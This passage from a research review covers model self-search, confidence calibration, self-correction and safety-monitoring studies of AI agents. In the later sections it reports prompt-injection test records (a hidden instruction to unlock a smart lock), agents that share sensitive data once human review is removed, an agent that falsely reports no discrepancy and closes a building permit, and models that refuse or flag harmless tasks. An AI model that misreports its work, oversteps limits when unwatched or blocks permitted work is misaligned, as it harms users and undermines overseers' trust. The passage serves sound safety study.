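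The probe experiments described earlier suggest that models store some answers they almost never produce, so a rare correct answer may not be a guess. The pass@1024 score can't distinguish stored answers from guesses. One way to check for guessing is to compare the 1,024 responses to a question with the correct answer to a different question of the same type. If the responses to one "what year" question often include the year that answers another, a high score is little evidence of what the model has stored.

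A correct answer can appear beside false evidence. One question from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research problems, requires identifying a footballer from clues and finding how many league goals he scored for the club he left. The answer is 76. A Llama 3.2 3B model wrote a search result in which Daniel Sturridge had scored 76 league goals for Manchester City before joining Liverpool. Sturridge joined Liverpool from Chelsea and scored far fewer goals for City. The model had trained on the test questions, with a reward for matching its own most common answer. It scored 6.2% on BrowseComp without search and 4.1% with real search results.

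*LiveSearchBench* (2025) reports that models without search can match or beat models with search on older question sets. But it gives models without search several attempts at each question and counts the answer as correct if any attempt is right, while models with search get only one attempt. This shows that models can produce many of the answers without search, but not that a user would get better answers that way.

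### Deciding when to search

A model that has stored many answers could save money by searching only when it needs to. Fan and colleagues proposed a rule based on entropy, here the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. The rule tracks H over the model's first search query. If H rises, the system treats this as a sign of uncertainty and uses real search. Otherwise, the model writes its own search results. The first query always went to real search, so the model's results could replace real ones only in later searches.

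The rule reduced the number of searches per question, including self-written ones, by 20–42% compared with using real results throughout. The average score on the six sets rose by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 for Qwen2.5 3B, but fell by 0.6 for Llama 3.2 3B and 3.4 for Qwen2.5 7B. On SimpleQA, where the models most needed real search, the score fell for all four, by 2.5 to 6 points.

This may be because the entropy of a query mostly reflects how predictable its wording is. In the library example, a model could write "year town library opened" with low entropy whether or not it had stored the date.

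*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to judge whether its search is complete, so that it can continue if it isn't. To check whether the benefit came only from extra searches, the researchers replaced the model's judgements with random ones in otherwise identical training, and concluded that the content of the judgements mattered. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tests decisions about whether to search, using 400 questions. Half depend on facts in news articles from November 2025, and the rest are general questions on the same themes. A model with good judgement should search much more often for the first kind.

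### Facts newer than the training data

Fan and colleagues conclude that external search is unnecessary in many cases. But their six main question sets date from 2017 to 2022 and draw mostly on Wikipedia, the kind of material that models have stored. Stronger models can answer more of these older questions from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested models without retrieval on 3,869 questions from search tests. A DeepSeek model answered 36.7% correctly and Qwen3-32B 18.6%.

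*LiveSearchBench* tests SSRL on newer facts. Its questions come from changes made to Wikidata, a public database, from September to December 2021 and from May to August 2025. The SSRL version of Llama 3.2 3B scored 45.3% on the 2021 facts and 18.4% on the 2025 facts. These scores probably don't measure self-search, because the paper lists SSRL among the methods that use retrieval. When answering directly, without search, the same Llama model got only 3.3% of the 2025 questions right, so it could hardly have reached 18.4% by writing its own search results.

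The models without search are therefore a better guide to what self-search could achieve on new facts. Llama 3.2 3B scored 17.0% on the 2021 facts and 3.3% on the 2025 facts when answering directly, and Qwen2.5 14B scored 20.9% and 7.0%. Some of the correct answers on the 2025 facts may be guesses, since questions such as which country will host a conference have few plausible answers. Models with real search also did worse on the newer questions, so those questions may be harder in general.

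More recent models show the same pattern. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) contains 335 human-written questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every tested model answered fewer than 2% of them correctly, while the best model on BrowseComp found the answer to 44.5% of the questions within four attempts. With search, eleven models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51–77% on BrowseComp but only 28–43% on LiveBrowseComp. People solved about 30% of each set, which suggests that the new questions are not simply harder to research. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which has 800 questions based on recent facts, reports scores below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them.

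*LiveBrowseComp* also reports that stored knowledge guides search even when real search is available. In more than half of the models' queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved material. The researchers then removed every document that supported the correct answer but left the search tool working. Six models scored an average of 6.2%, compared with 26.1% with no tools. The researchers take this as evidence that the models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. Some of the drop could also be reasonable caution, since repeated searches that find no support are some reason to doubt the first answer.

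## Do a model's confidence reports and self-checks count as evidence?

Confidence reports and self-checks can be evidence about the model, and so about how far to trust its answer, but they add no information about the world beyond what the question and the weights already contain. Comparing repeated answers can reveal questions that a model answers inconsistently, but not the mistakes it makes every time. Recent models often improve their answers by checking them when a solution is easy to test. Checking seems to help much less with single facts.

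### Three signals

Suppose a model says that the town library opened in 1911. The user could ask how sure it is, ask the original question in ten separate conversations, or tell it to look for mistakes in its answer.

A stated confidence is a number the model generates about its own chance of being right. A reader can learn something about the world from it only if it matches the model's record. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with "90%" confidence are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels.

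Agreement among a model's answers measures how concentrated those answers are. Models tend to give stable answers about facts that many training texts repeat, and those answers are usually true, but a popular misconception can be just as stable. When a model critiques its own answer, it produces objections with that answer in its context. This can help if the model recalls a stored fact or does a calculation that it skipped in its first attempt.

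Someone who could perfectly read the model's weights would learn nothing new from any of the three, but a user can. A user who sees that the model gave ten different years learns that "1911" was close to a guess. But a calibrated confidence of 60% already sums up the model's evidence, so treating it as additional evidence for 1911 would be the double counting described earlier.

Timing also changes what a stated confidence means. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence given before the model thinks from confidence given after it answers. With x for the question, z for the reasoning trace and ŷ for the answer, these are:

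P(correct | x) and P(correct | x, z, ŷ)

A model might reasonably report a 30% chance of correctly dating a small-town library, then recall several related facts and report 70% confidence in the year it reached.

### Semantic entropy

Answers can agree in meaning and differ in wording, so counting identical strings understates agreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure that compares meanings:

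1. Sample several answers to the question from one model, changing only the random draw. Their main experiments used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. GPT-3.5 made this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability of each meaning. The standard version adds up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in a group. A simpler version uses each group's share of the answers, and performed about as well.
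4. Calculate the entropy of these probabilities:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose seven of the ten answers say 1911 in various wordings, two say 1913 and one says 1921. Then:

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Ten different years would give the maximum, 2.30 nats, and ten identical years would give 0, whether or not that year is correct. The calculation doesn't use the true year, so the first case scores 0.80 even if the library opened in 1921.

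Farquhar and colleagues say the method is meant to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They say the method doesn't cover errors a model makes consistently.

They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Scoring at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scoring gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. A self-check called P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "true", averaged 0.698.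 The models' wrong answers therefore often varied enough in meaning from sample to sample to be detected.

The grouping step can also go wrong. Asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

### Mistakes that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that can't be caught by checking whether a model's answers agree. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question, and they called the error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors fell sharply with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors, but a larger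 share of their errors were ones that resampling can't reveal.

The researchers then tested four detection methods on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for three of the methods and for a version of the probe that uses a second model.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
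| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy collapses largely because the researchers selected these errors for their lack of disagreement. The drops in the other rows are more informative. They suggest that a repeated mistake is harder to distinguish from knowledge using the model's self-check, or even its internal state.

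The second model helped because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The second model doesn't have to be larger. On science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the score for Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.845.

### The early record of self-correction

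A critique could do more than a score, since it might lead the model to a better answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by having models answer a question, review their answer, then answer again with the review available. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On 100 closed-book questions from HotpotQA, its accuracy stayed at 49% after one round and fell to 43% after two.

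GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of self-checking. The wrong options often sound relevant, and asking the model to look for problems seems to have pushed it toward one of them.

Earlier studies had reported large gains, which Huang and colleagues traced to three features of their designs:

- Access to the correct answer. Some studies stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was right. Under this rule, GPT-4's HotpotQA score rose from 49% to 59%. The rule lets outside information in through selection.
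- Weak first instructions. In a task that required sentences containing specified words, self-correction had raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. Better initial instructions gave 81.8% without any correction, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.
- Unequal computation. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another scored 83.0% on the mathematics problems with nine responses. A simple majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

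Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of research up to May 2024. They found no convincing case in which prompting alone let a model correct itself on general tasks. Models did correct themselves when they had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or had been trained on large sets of feedback.

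It also worked on a few tasks that are unusually easy to check. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name as a separate question. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the hard part was producing the feedback, because models could usually correct an answer once reliable feedback had identified the error.

### Self-correction in newer models

Reasoning models often review their answers without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these reviews in eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each model on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every point where a trace reached a possible answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks.

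Over 90% of the reviews kept the existing answer, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer used 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. That gain is small for the number of tokens used, but the 2023 experiments found no gain.

The researchers also trained two smaller models on traces cut off at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth. Training on the longest traces, which contain the most text that looks like self-correction, led to accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers.

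There is some evidence of real error recovery. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' mathematical reasoning and found that even models without reasoning training could recover from them. But a planted error may be easier to notice than one the model would make itself.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) re-examined prompted self-correction in five recent models. Their tasks included Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after correction, and the share of all HLE answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

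| Model | SAT | HLE | HLE: wrong to right | HLE: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

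On SAT, correction turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 11% of answers right, then replaced more than three quarters of those correct answers. This looks more like answering the questions again than finding mistakes. Part of the gain may come from changing answers that were mostly wrong, as with undirected perturbations. Only the HLE gains of DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant.

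The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds as a general rule. Recent models can correct themselves on problems with a clear test, and reasoning models gain slightly from reviews they start on their own. The finding is still a reason for caution on questions without such a test, and *AhaPro* (2026) still describes self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable. Stav and colleagues also compared correction, which took two or three calls to the model, only with a single first attempt. They did not test it against a majority vote using the same number of calls, a comparison that debate had failed in 2023.

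### When checking is easier than answering

Self-correction works well on SAT because checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2024) measured how much a model can gain from this difference. They sampled 128 answers per question, had the same model judge each one and filtered the answers by its verdicts. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy before filtering.

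Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and when it checks them, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 57%. If it accepts 80% of both, accuracy stays at 40%, however strict the check seems.

On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing, because checking a grid also takes some reasoning. On Natural Questions, no Qwen2 model gained even one point. The largest answered 41.5% correctly without filtering.

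Song and colleagues suggest that producing a fact and checking it both depend on whether the model learned it in training. If the weights associate the library only with 1921, the model will write 1921 and then label it correct. Unlike a completed Sudoku grid, which can be checked against the puzzle's rules, the year 1921 contains nothing to check. The study tested 2024 models without instruction training, and its check used only the probability of the label "Correct", so a longer check might find more errors.

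Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show that a model can partly store a fact. They trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. Later training on unrelated material damaged their ability to produce the facts more than their ability to recognise them.

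GPT-5.4 was also better at checking basketball scores from around 2013 than at producing them. It gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted a true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Given one true score and one false score to check, it would accept only the true one in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), only the false one in 2.4%, both in about 10% and neither in about 18%. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between producing and checking.

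But Alice supplied the right score, whereas in a self-check the model proposes the score itself. The wrong scores it proposes are the ones it finds most plausible, so it will probably reject fewer of them.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a perfect checker could find an answer by testing every possibility. However, a checker with GPT-5.4's error rates that tested 100 possible years for the library would accept about 12 wrong ones, and would reject the right one a fifth of the time.

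A model can also accept an outdated fact as correct. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version in training, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones.

### How accurate are stated confidences?

Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, then average the distance between confidence and accuracy:

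ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. If a model's reported confidence is 90% on each of 100 answers and 60 are right, its ECE is 0.30. Reporting 60% on every answer would bring the ECE to 0, but wouldn't show which 60 answers to trust. To be useful, confidence reports must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Without special training, models are usually overconfident about facts. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model without such training had an average confidence of 0.93 when it was right and 0.84 when it was wrong. When its stated confidence was at least 0.7, it was right only 23.6% of the time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of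 23.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims. Combining the model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning reduced the error to 12.9 points.

Reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found little difference between the confidence estimates of reasoning models and those of ordinary instruction-tuned models on short factual questions.

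Training can improve a model's confidence reports considerably. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, calibration training raised accuracy from 23.6% to 78.1% on answers the model gave with a stated confidence of 0.7 or more. The trained model was that confident on only 62 of 500 questions. It was still overconfident when it stated a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7, where 37.6% of its answers were right.

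*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe of a reasoning model's internal state gave well-calibrated estimates of the model's reliability even when the model's stated confidence was not well calibrated. Training Qwen3-14B to state the probe's estimate cut its expected calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kinds of questions used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other kinds.

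The same paper cites Kumaran (2026), who found that a model's stated confidence is a far better predictor of whether it will submit an answer or abstain than of whether the answer is right. An untrained model's "95%" may therefore reflect its readiness to commit to an answer more than its chance of being correct.

### Deciding when to look something up

A calibrated report is valuable when a system has to choose between answering from memory and searching. Suppose a wrong answer costs L, a search costs c and a search always settles the question. If the model's chance of being right is p, searching is worthwhile when:

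(1 − p) × L > c

If an error costs 10 and a search costs 1, the system should search whenever its chance of answering correctly from memory is below 90%. At 60%, answering from memory has an expected cost of 4, so the search is worth it. At 95%, the expected cost is 0.5, so searching would waste money. A model that reports 93% confidence when its real chance is 60% skips the search, which saves 1 but leaves an expected error cost of 4.

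The system can use the number to decide whether to check the council's page, which, unlike the number, is evidence of when the library opened. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using semantic entropy in the same way, to decide when a system should search, warn the user or decline to answer. In the example above, the split of seven, two and one could trigger a search. Ten identical wrong years would not trigger one, so a system that relies on this rule should also look up a random sample of the answers that are the same every time.

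## Does writing a risk analysis make a model's decisions safer?

Writing a risk analysis sometimes makes a model's decisions safer, but not reliably. Some models become more cautious about everything, including harmless requests, and some describe a danger correctly but go ahead anyway. A plain safety reminder can provide part of the benefit without any analysis. For four open models from 2025, researchers could usually predict, before the model wrote any reasoning, whether it would refuse a request.

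### Flagging danger everywhere

In the R-Judge test described earlier, Yuan and colleagues had models analyse an agent's record before labelling it safe or unsafe. The results are from 2024 and cover 11 models. Of the 569 records, 414 involve attacks, in which somebody has hidden an instruction in text the agent reads. One note, for example, contains an instruction to give a stranger access to the user's smart lock. The other 155 involve no attacker, but an ordinary task may still go wrong.

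The main score was F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o had the highest F1, at 74.45%. Yuan and colleagues report that no other model clearly beat random guessing, which would score 51.32%. But random guessing is a weak baseline here. A program that flagged every record as unsafe would score 69.0%, because about 53% of the records are unsafe and F1 gives no direct credit for recognizing safe ones.

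GPT-4o flagged 91.5% of the unsafe attack records but labeled only 42.06% of the safe ones as safe. In total, it flagged 307 of the 414 records, and 183 of those flags (60%) were right. Since 48% of the attack records were unsafe, a flag raises the chance that a record is unsafe only from 48% to 60%, even though the analysis may describe a serious danger in detail. GPT-4o's "safe" labels were rarer but more useful, since 84% of them were right.

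Llama 2 7B is a more extreme case. It flagged 91.5% of unsafe attack records, the same share as GPT-4o, but it also flagged 92.5% of the safe ones. Its flags were right 48% of the time, so they didn't help a user tell unsafe records from safe ones. Its analyses still scored 86.75 out of 100, compared with 93 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4 scored the analyses of unsafe records only, comparing each with a human description of the risk. A model could score well by warning of the same danger every time.

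The value of a flag depends on how much more often the model raises it when there is real danger:

gap = share of unsafe cases flagged − share of safe cases flagged

The gap is 100 points for a perfect monitor and about zero for one that flags everything, flags nothing or flags at random. The table shows this gap for the prompting and fine-tuning comparisons that Yuan and colleagues ran on the full set of records.

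| Model and prompt | Unsafe records flagged (%) | Safe records flagged (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 85.0 | 48.3 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o, two worked examples | 76.7 | 33.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o, list of risk types | 89.7 | 69.5 | 20.2 |
| ChatGPT, basic prompt | 38.7 | 37.2 | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT, list of risk types | 82.3 | 56.9 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, list of risk types | 53.7 | 43.1 | 10.6 |
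| Llama Guard 2 8B, list of risk types | 74.0 | 35.7 | 38.3 |

A list of possible risks made GPT-4o flag more safe and unsafe records, but most of the additional flags were on safe ones, so its flags became less informative. The same list helped ChatGPT, which barely distinguished safe from unsafe records without it. Two worked examples left GPT-4o's F1 almost unchanged but widened its gap by 6.5 points.

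Llama Guard 2, which Meta fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe, writes no analysis. It still had a wider gap than GPT-4o with the same list, and a much wider one than Llama 3 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model. An older version of Llama Guard labelled almost every record safe, so this kind of training doesn't always work. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing, because Llama Guard 2 was also trained differently from the other models. A direct test would have GPT-4o label the same records with and without an analysis.

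Some of GPT-4o's mistakes suggest that its analyses and its labels were only loosely connected. In some safe records, it described the agent's actions as generally safe, with a few potential concerns, but then chose "unsafe". In some unsafe records, it noted that the agent should have asked the user for confirmation, but still chose "safe". Other mistakes came from missing knowledge. In one record, the agent posted a Twitter link that let anyone edit a file when it should have allowed only comments, and GPT-4o did not recognise the risk.

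### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

An agent has to act as well as judge. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested judgement and action on the same 328 cases. They first had agents carry out tasks in a simulated environment, where a language model plays the part of the software tools, and kept the runs in which an agent did something risky. They then built three tests from each run:

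1. Knowledge. The model reads a short general description and says whether the action is risky. In one case, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.
2. Identification. The model reads the full record of the run, with every command and result, and answers the same question.
3. Execution. The model takes over the run just before the risky action and decides what to do next. It passes only if an evaluator model gives its actions the top safety score.

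All nine models passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests. On average, they passed 78.2% of the identification tests, with scores from 60.4% for GPT-4 to 88.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The abstract reports a drop of over 23% between these two tests, but the average drop calculated from the figures for individual models is 21 points. On the execution test, the models passed 13.3% of the cases on average, and none passed more than 25.6%. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model, passed 15.6%.

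The knowledge scores may overstate what the models know, because every case was risky, so a model could pass by always answering "yes". The execution scores probably exaggerate how often agents act unsafely in general, because the cases came from runs in which an agent had already gone wrong and the test required a perfect safety score. But these problems don't explain why DeepSeek-R1 recognised 88.4% of the risky runs but avoided the risk in only 15.6% of them.

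As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose using two more copies of the same model. One, the abstractor, turns the detailed record into a general description like the ones in the knowledge test. The other, the verifier, uses that description to check an action before it takes effect. If the verifier finds a risk, it writes a critique and the agent must propose something else. In one case, an agent was about to share a user's financial data. Without the abstractor, the verifier flagged the date range, but with it, the verifier flagged that the agent was sending sensitive information without the user's consent.

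With the verifier and abstractor added, the average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14.0% to 69.3% across eight models. The paper reports this rise of 55.3 percentage points as a 55.3% reduction in risky actions. A prompt with safety guidelines raised the pass rate to 45.3% on its own, which is 24 points lower than with the verifier and abstractor.

The verifier has the same weights as the agent and reads the same record, so it can't add information about the world, though it can help the model use what it has stored. The system also holds back each action until the verifier accepts it or the rounds run out, whereas a model that only writes its own analysis before acting can ignore it.

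Helpfulness scores suggest that the verifier didn't reduce risky actions just by rejecting everything. On a scale from 0 to 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.45 with the verifier and abstractor, 1.52 with the safety prompt and 0.99 with neither. But these scores come from the same risky cases, so they don't show how often the verifier would interrupt a harmless task.

### When no safe action fulfils the request

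Newer models act more safely, but they still have trouble when safety requires them not to do what the user asked. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, studied this with 1,249 test cases built from the non-attack records in R-Judge. They stopped each record at a critical moment and had 20 models write the next thought and action. For each case, let F be the set of actions that would carry out the request as stated, and S the set of actions that avoid the risk. A safe path exists if some action belongs to both sets. If none does, then:

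F ∩ S = ∅

Suppose a user asks an agent to switch off every device in the house, including a refrigerator full of food. The agent can't do this and keep the food cold, so it should ask, suggest something else or refuse. If the user asks it to switch off only the devices nobody needs overnight, the agent can comply and leave the refrigerator on.

The frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted unsafely in 5.4–7.4% of cases with a safe path and 26.8–40.0% of cases without one. The other general-purpose open-weight models did so in 12.0–21.5% and 57.9–82.6% of cases, respectively. All 20 models acted unsafely more often without a safe path.

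A model can do well on the safe-path cases with little risk analysis. Frontier models mostly carried out these requests or gathered more information, and about 90% of those actions were safe. Cases without a safe path require more analysis, because an agent that doesn't notice the danger will usually do the harmful thing. When frontier models avoided the harmful action, they most often proposed an alternative.

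Three judge models also rated how clearly the model recognised the risk in each written thought, from no recognition to a description of what could follow. Models acted more safely after thoughts that treated the risk as a reason for concern. But even after Llama 3.1 8B had spelled out the likely consequences, about half of its actions were unsafe. In the most common kind of failure, the model didn't recognise the risk at all in its thought and carried out the request, so many failures were not cases of a model ignoring its own analysis.

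The link between recognition and safe action is a correlation, which could arise because models tend to both mention and avoid obvious dangers. Ratings of thoughts are also less reliable than ratings of actions, since people often disagreed about how much recognition a thought showed. To check whether the written thought mattered, Shang and colleagues reran 150 cases with four models that gave only an action. All four were still much less safe without a safe path, and frontier models were safer than open-weight ones. These patterns therefore don't depend on written thoughts, although the thoughts may have affected some individual decisions.

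Small changes to a case could also reverse a safe decision. When the researchers removed the chance for a person to review the action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe decisions became unsafe. When they changed how many people or things the action affected, only 14 of 78 did, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the first result. In one case, models withheld customers' personal data from an outside party until the case was changed so that the user had approved the sharing in advance and then become unavailable. The models then shared the data, even though it was just as sensitive and nobody could catch a mistake.

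### The analysis or the reminder

An instruction to write a risk analysis also reminds the model that safety matters, so if accuracy improves, the content of the analysis may not be the reason. *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with tests of agents that operate a simulated Android phone, with apps for messages, banking and social media. The benchmark counted an agent as refusing a task if it either declined or asked the user for consent. The tasks came in low-risk and high-risk versions. In one pair, the instruction was to share an image over Bluetooth. The image was harmless in the low-risk version and showed credit card details in the high-risk version.

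The safety prompt required the agent to write down safety considerations before making a plan. With this prompt, GPT-4o refused 36% of the high-risk tasks, up from 6% with the basic prompt, and still completed 82% of the low-risk tasks, down from 84%. The prompt therefore made GPT-4o more selective about which tasks it refused. But the prompt also included safety guidelines, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing down the considerations.

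The same prompt did not make every model selective. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, refused 67% of the high-risk tasks and 73% of the low-risk ones, a negative gap. Lee and colleagues also saw agents overlook safety considerations they had just written.

GPT-4o again recognised more risks than it acted on. When the researchers showed it only the dangerous content and asked about it, it detected 92% of the risks, but as an agent it acted on 36%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 92% and 66%. Attention may explain part of this difference, because the question isolated the dangerous memo or post, while the agent had to notice it among everything else on the screen. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no such difference, detecting 80% of the risks and acting on 82%.

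A warning can reduce unsafe actions even when the model isn't asked to write an analysis. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through 1,072 simulated work tasks under two sets of instructions. In the first, they told the agent that it was trusted to work independently within its normal duties. In the second, they prohibited actions outside normal operations and added, "You must pay attention to the safety risks of your own actions." Across both sets, a judge model rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe on average, with large differences between models.

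The warning lowered the unsafe rate for most models and most kinds of risk. It is unclear how much of that drop came from reminding the agents to be careful. Jia and colleagues compared the warning with a statement of trust, which may have made the agents bolder, instead of with neutral instructions. The warning also contained a rule about prohibited actions, which may account for some of the drop.

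The warning helped much less when the danger lay in misleading information or in a long series of steps. In one run, an agent had to prepare a building permit for closure. A summary stated that all inspections had passed, and a simulated user pressed the agent to hurry. The agent looked up the source records, which showed that the building still needed a second fire-safety inspection. It then falsely reported in a verification summary that it had found no discrepancy that would block closure, and closed the permit. A check that compares the agent's summary with the inspection record would correct this kind of error, which a general instruction to consider safety does not.

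Reasoning models seem to benefit strongly from safety instructions. Tang and colleagues found that safety guidelines raised DeepSeek-R1's pass rate from 15.6% to 69.2%, the largest gain of any model, but raised Llama 3.1 70B's only from 4.9% to 16.5%. Lee and colleagues tested models on high-risk tasks without risky images. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 refused 61% of these tasks with the basic prompt and 86% with the safety prompt, while GPT-4o refused 7% and 41%, respectively. Reasoning models may use their reasoning to apply an instruction that they would not have given themselves. But their training also differs from that of the other models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

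A cleaner experiment would give one group of agents only the reminder, have a second write an analysis with no safety guidelines, and give a third the reminder plus filler of the same length as an analysis. If the third group did as well as agents that received the reminder and wrote an analysis, the content of the analysis would have contributed little.

### Does the reasoning come before the decision?

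Some developers train models on the assumption that written reasoning improves safety decisions. The best-known method is deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). In outline, it works like this:

1. A model receives a request together with the developer's written safety policy. It reasons about how the policy applies, then answers.
2. A judge model that can read the policy selects the best examples.
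3. The developer removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules and apply them.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that the judge finds consistent with the policy.

Guan and colleagues claim that their trained models comply with fewer harmful requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones, although improving one usually worsens the other. Even if they are right, the written reasoning may not produce the better decisions. Training could teach the model to recognise a forbidden request immediately, and the reasoning would then justify a decision the model had already made.

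In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) looked for signs of this in four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,885 harmless requests and 2,500 harmful ones. The harmful requests came from difficult sets because the models did almost perfectly on the standard sets. Four classifier models labeled each final answer as a refusal or not.

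A probe trained on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning predicted the final decision with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, where chance is 0.5. A similar probe that used only the word the model had written did little better than chance. The signal for the decision became strong just as the model finished reading the request, before it had written anything.

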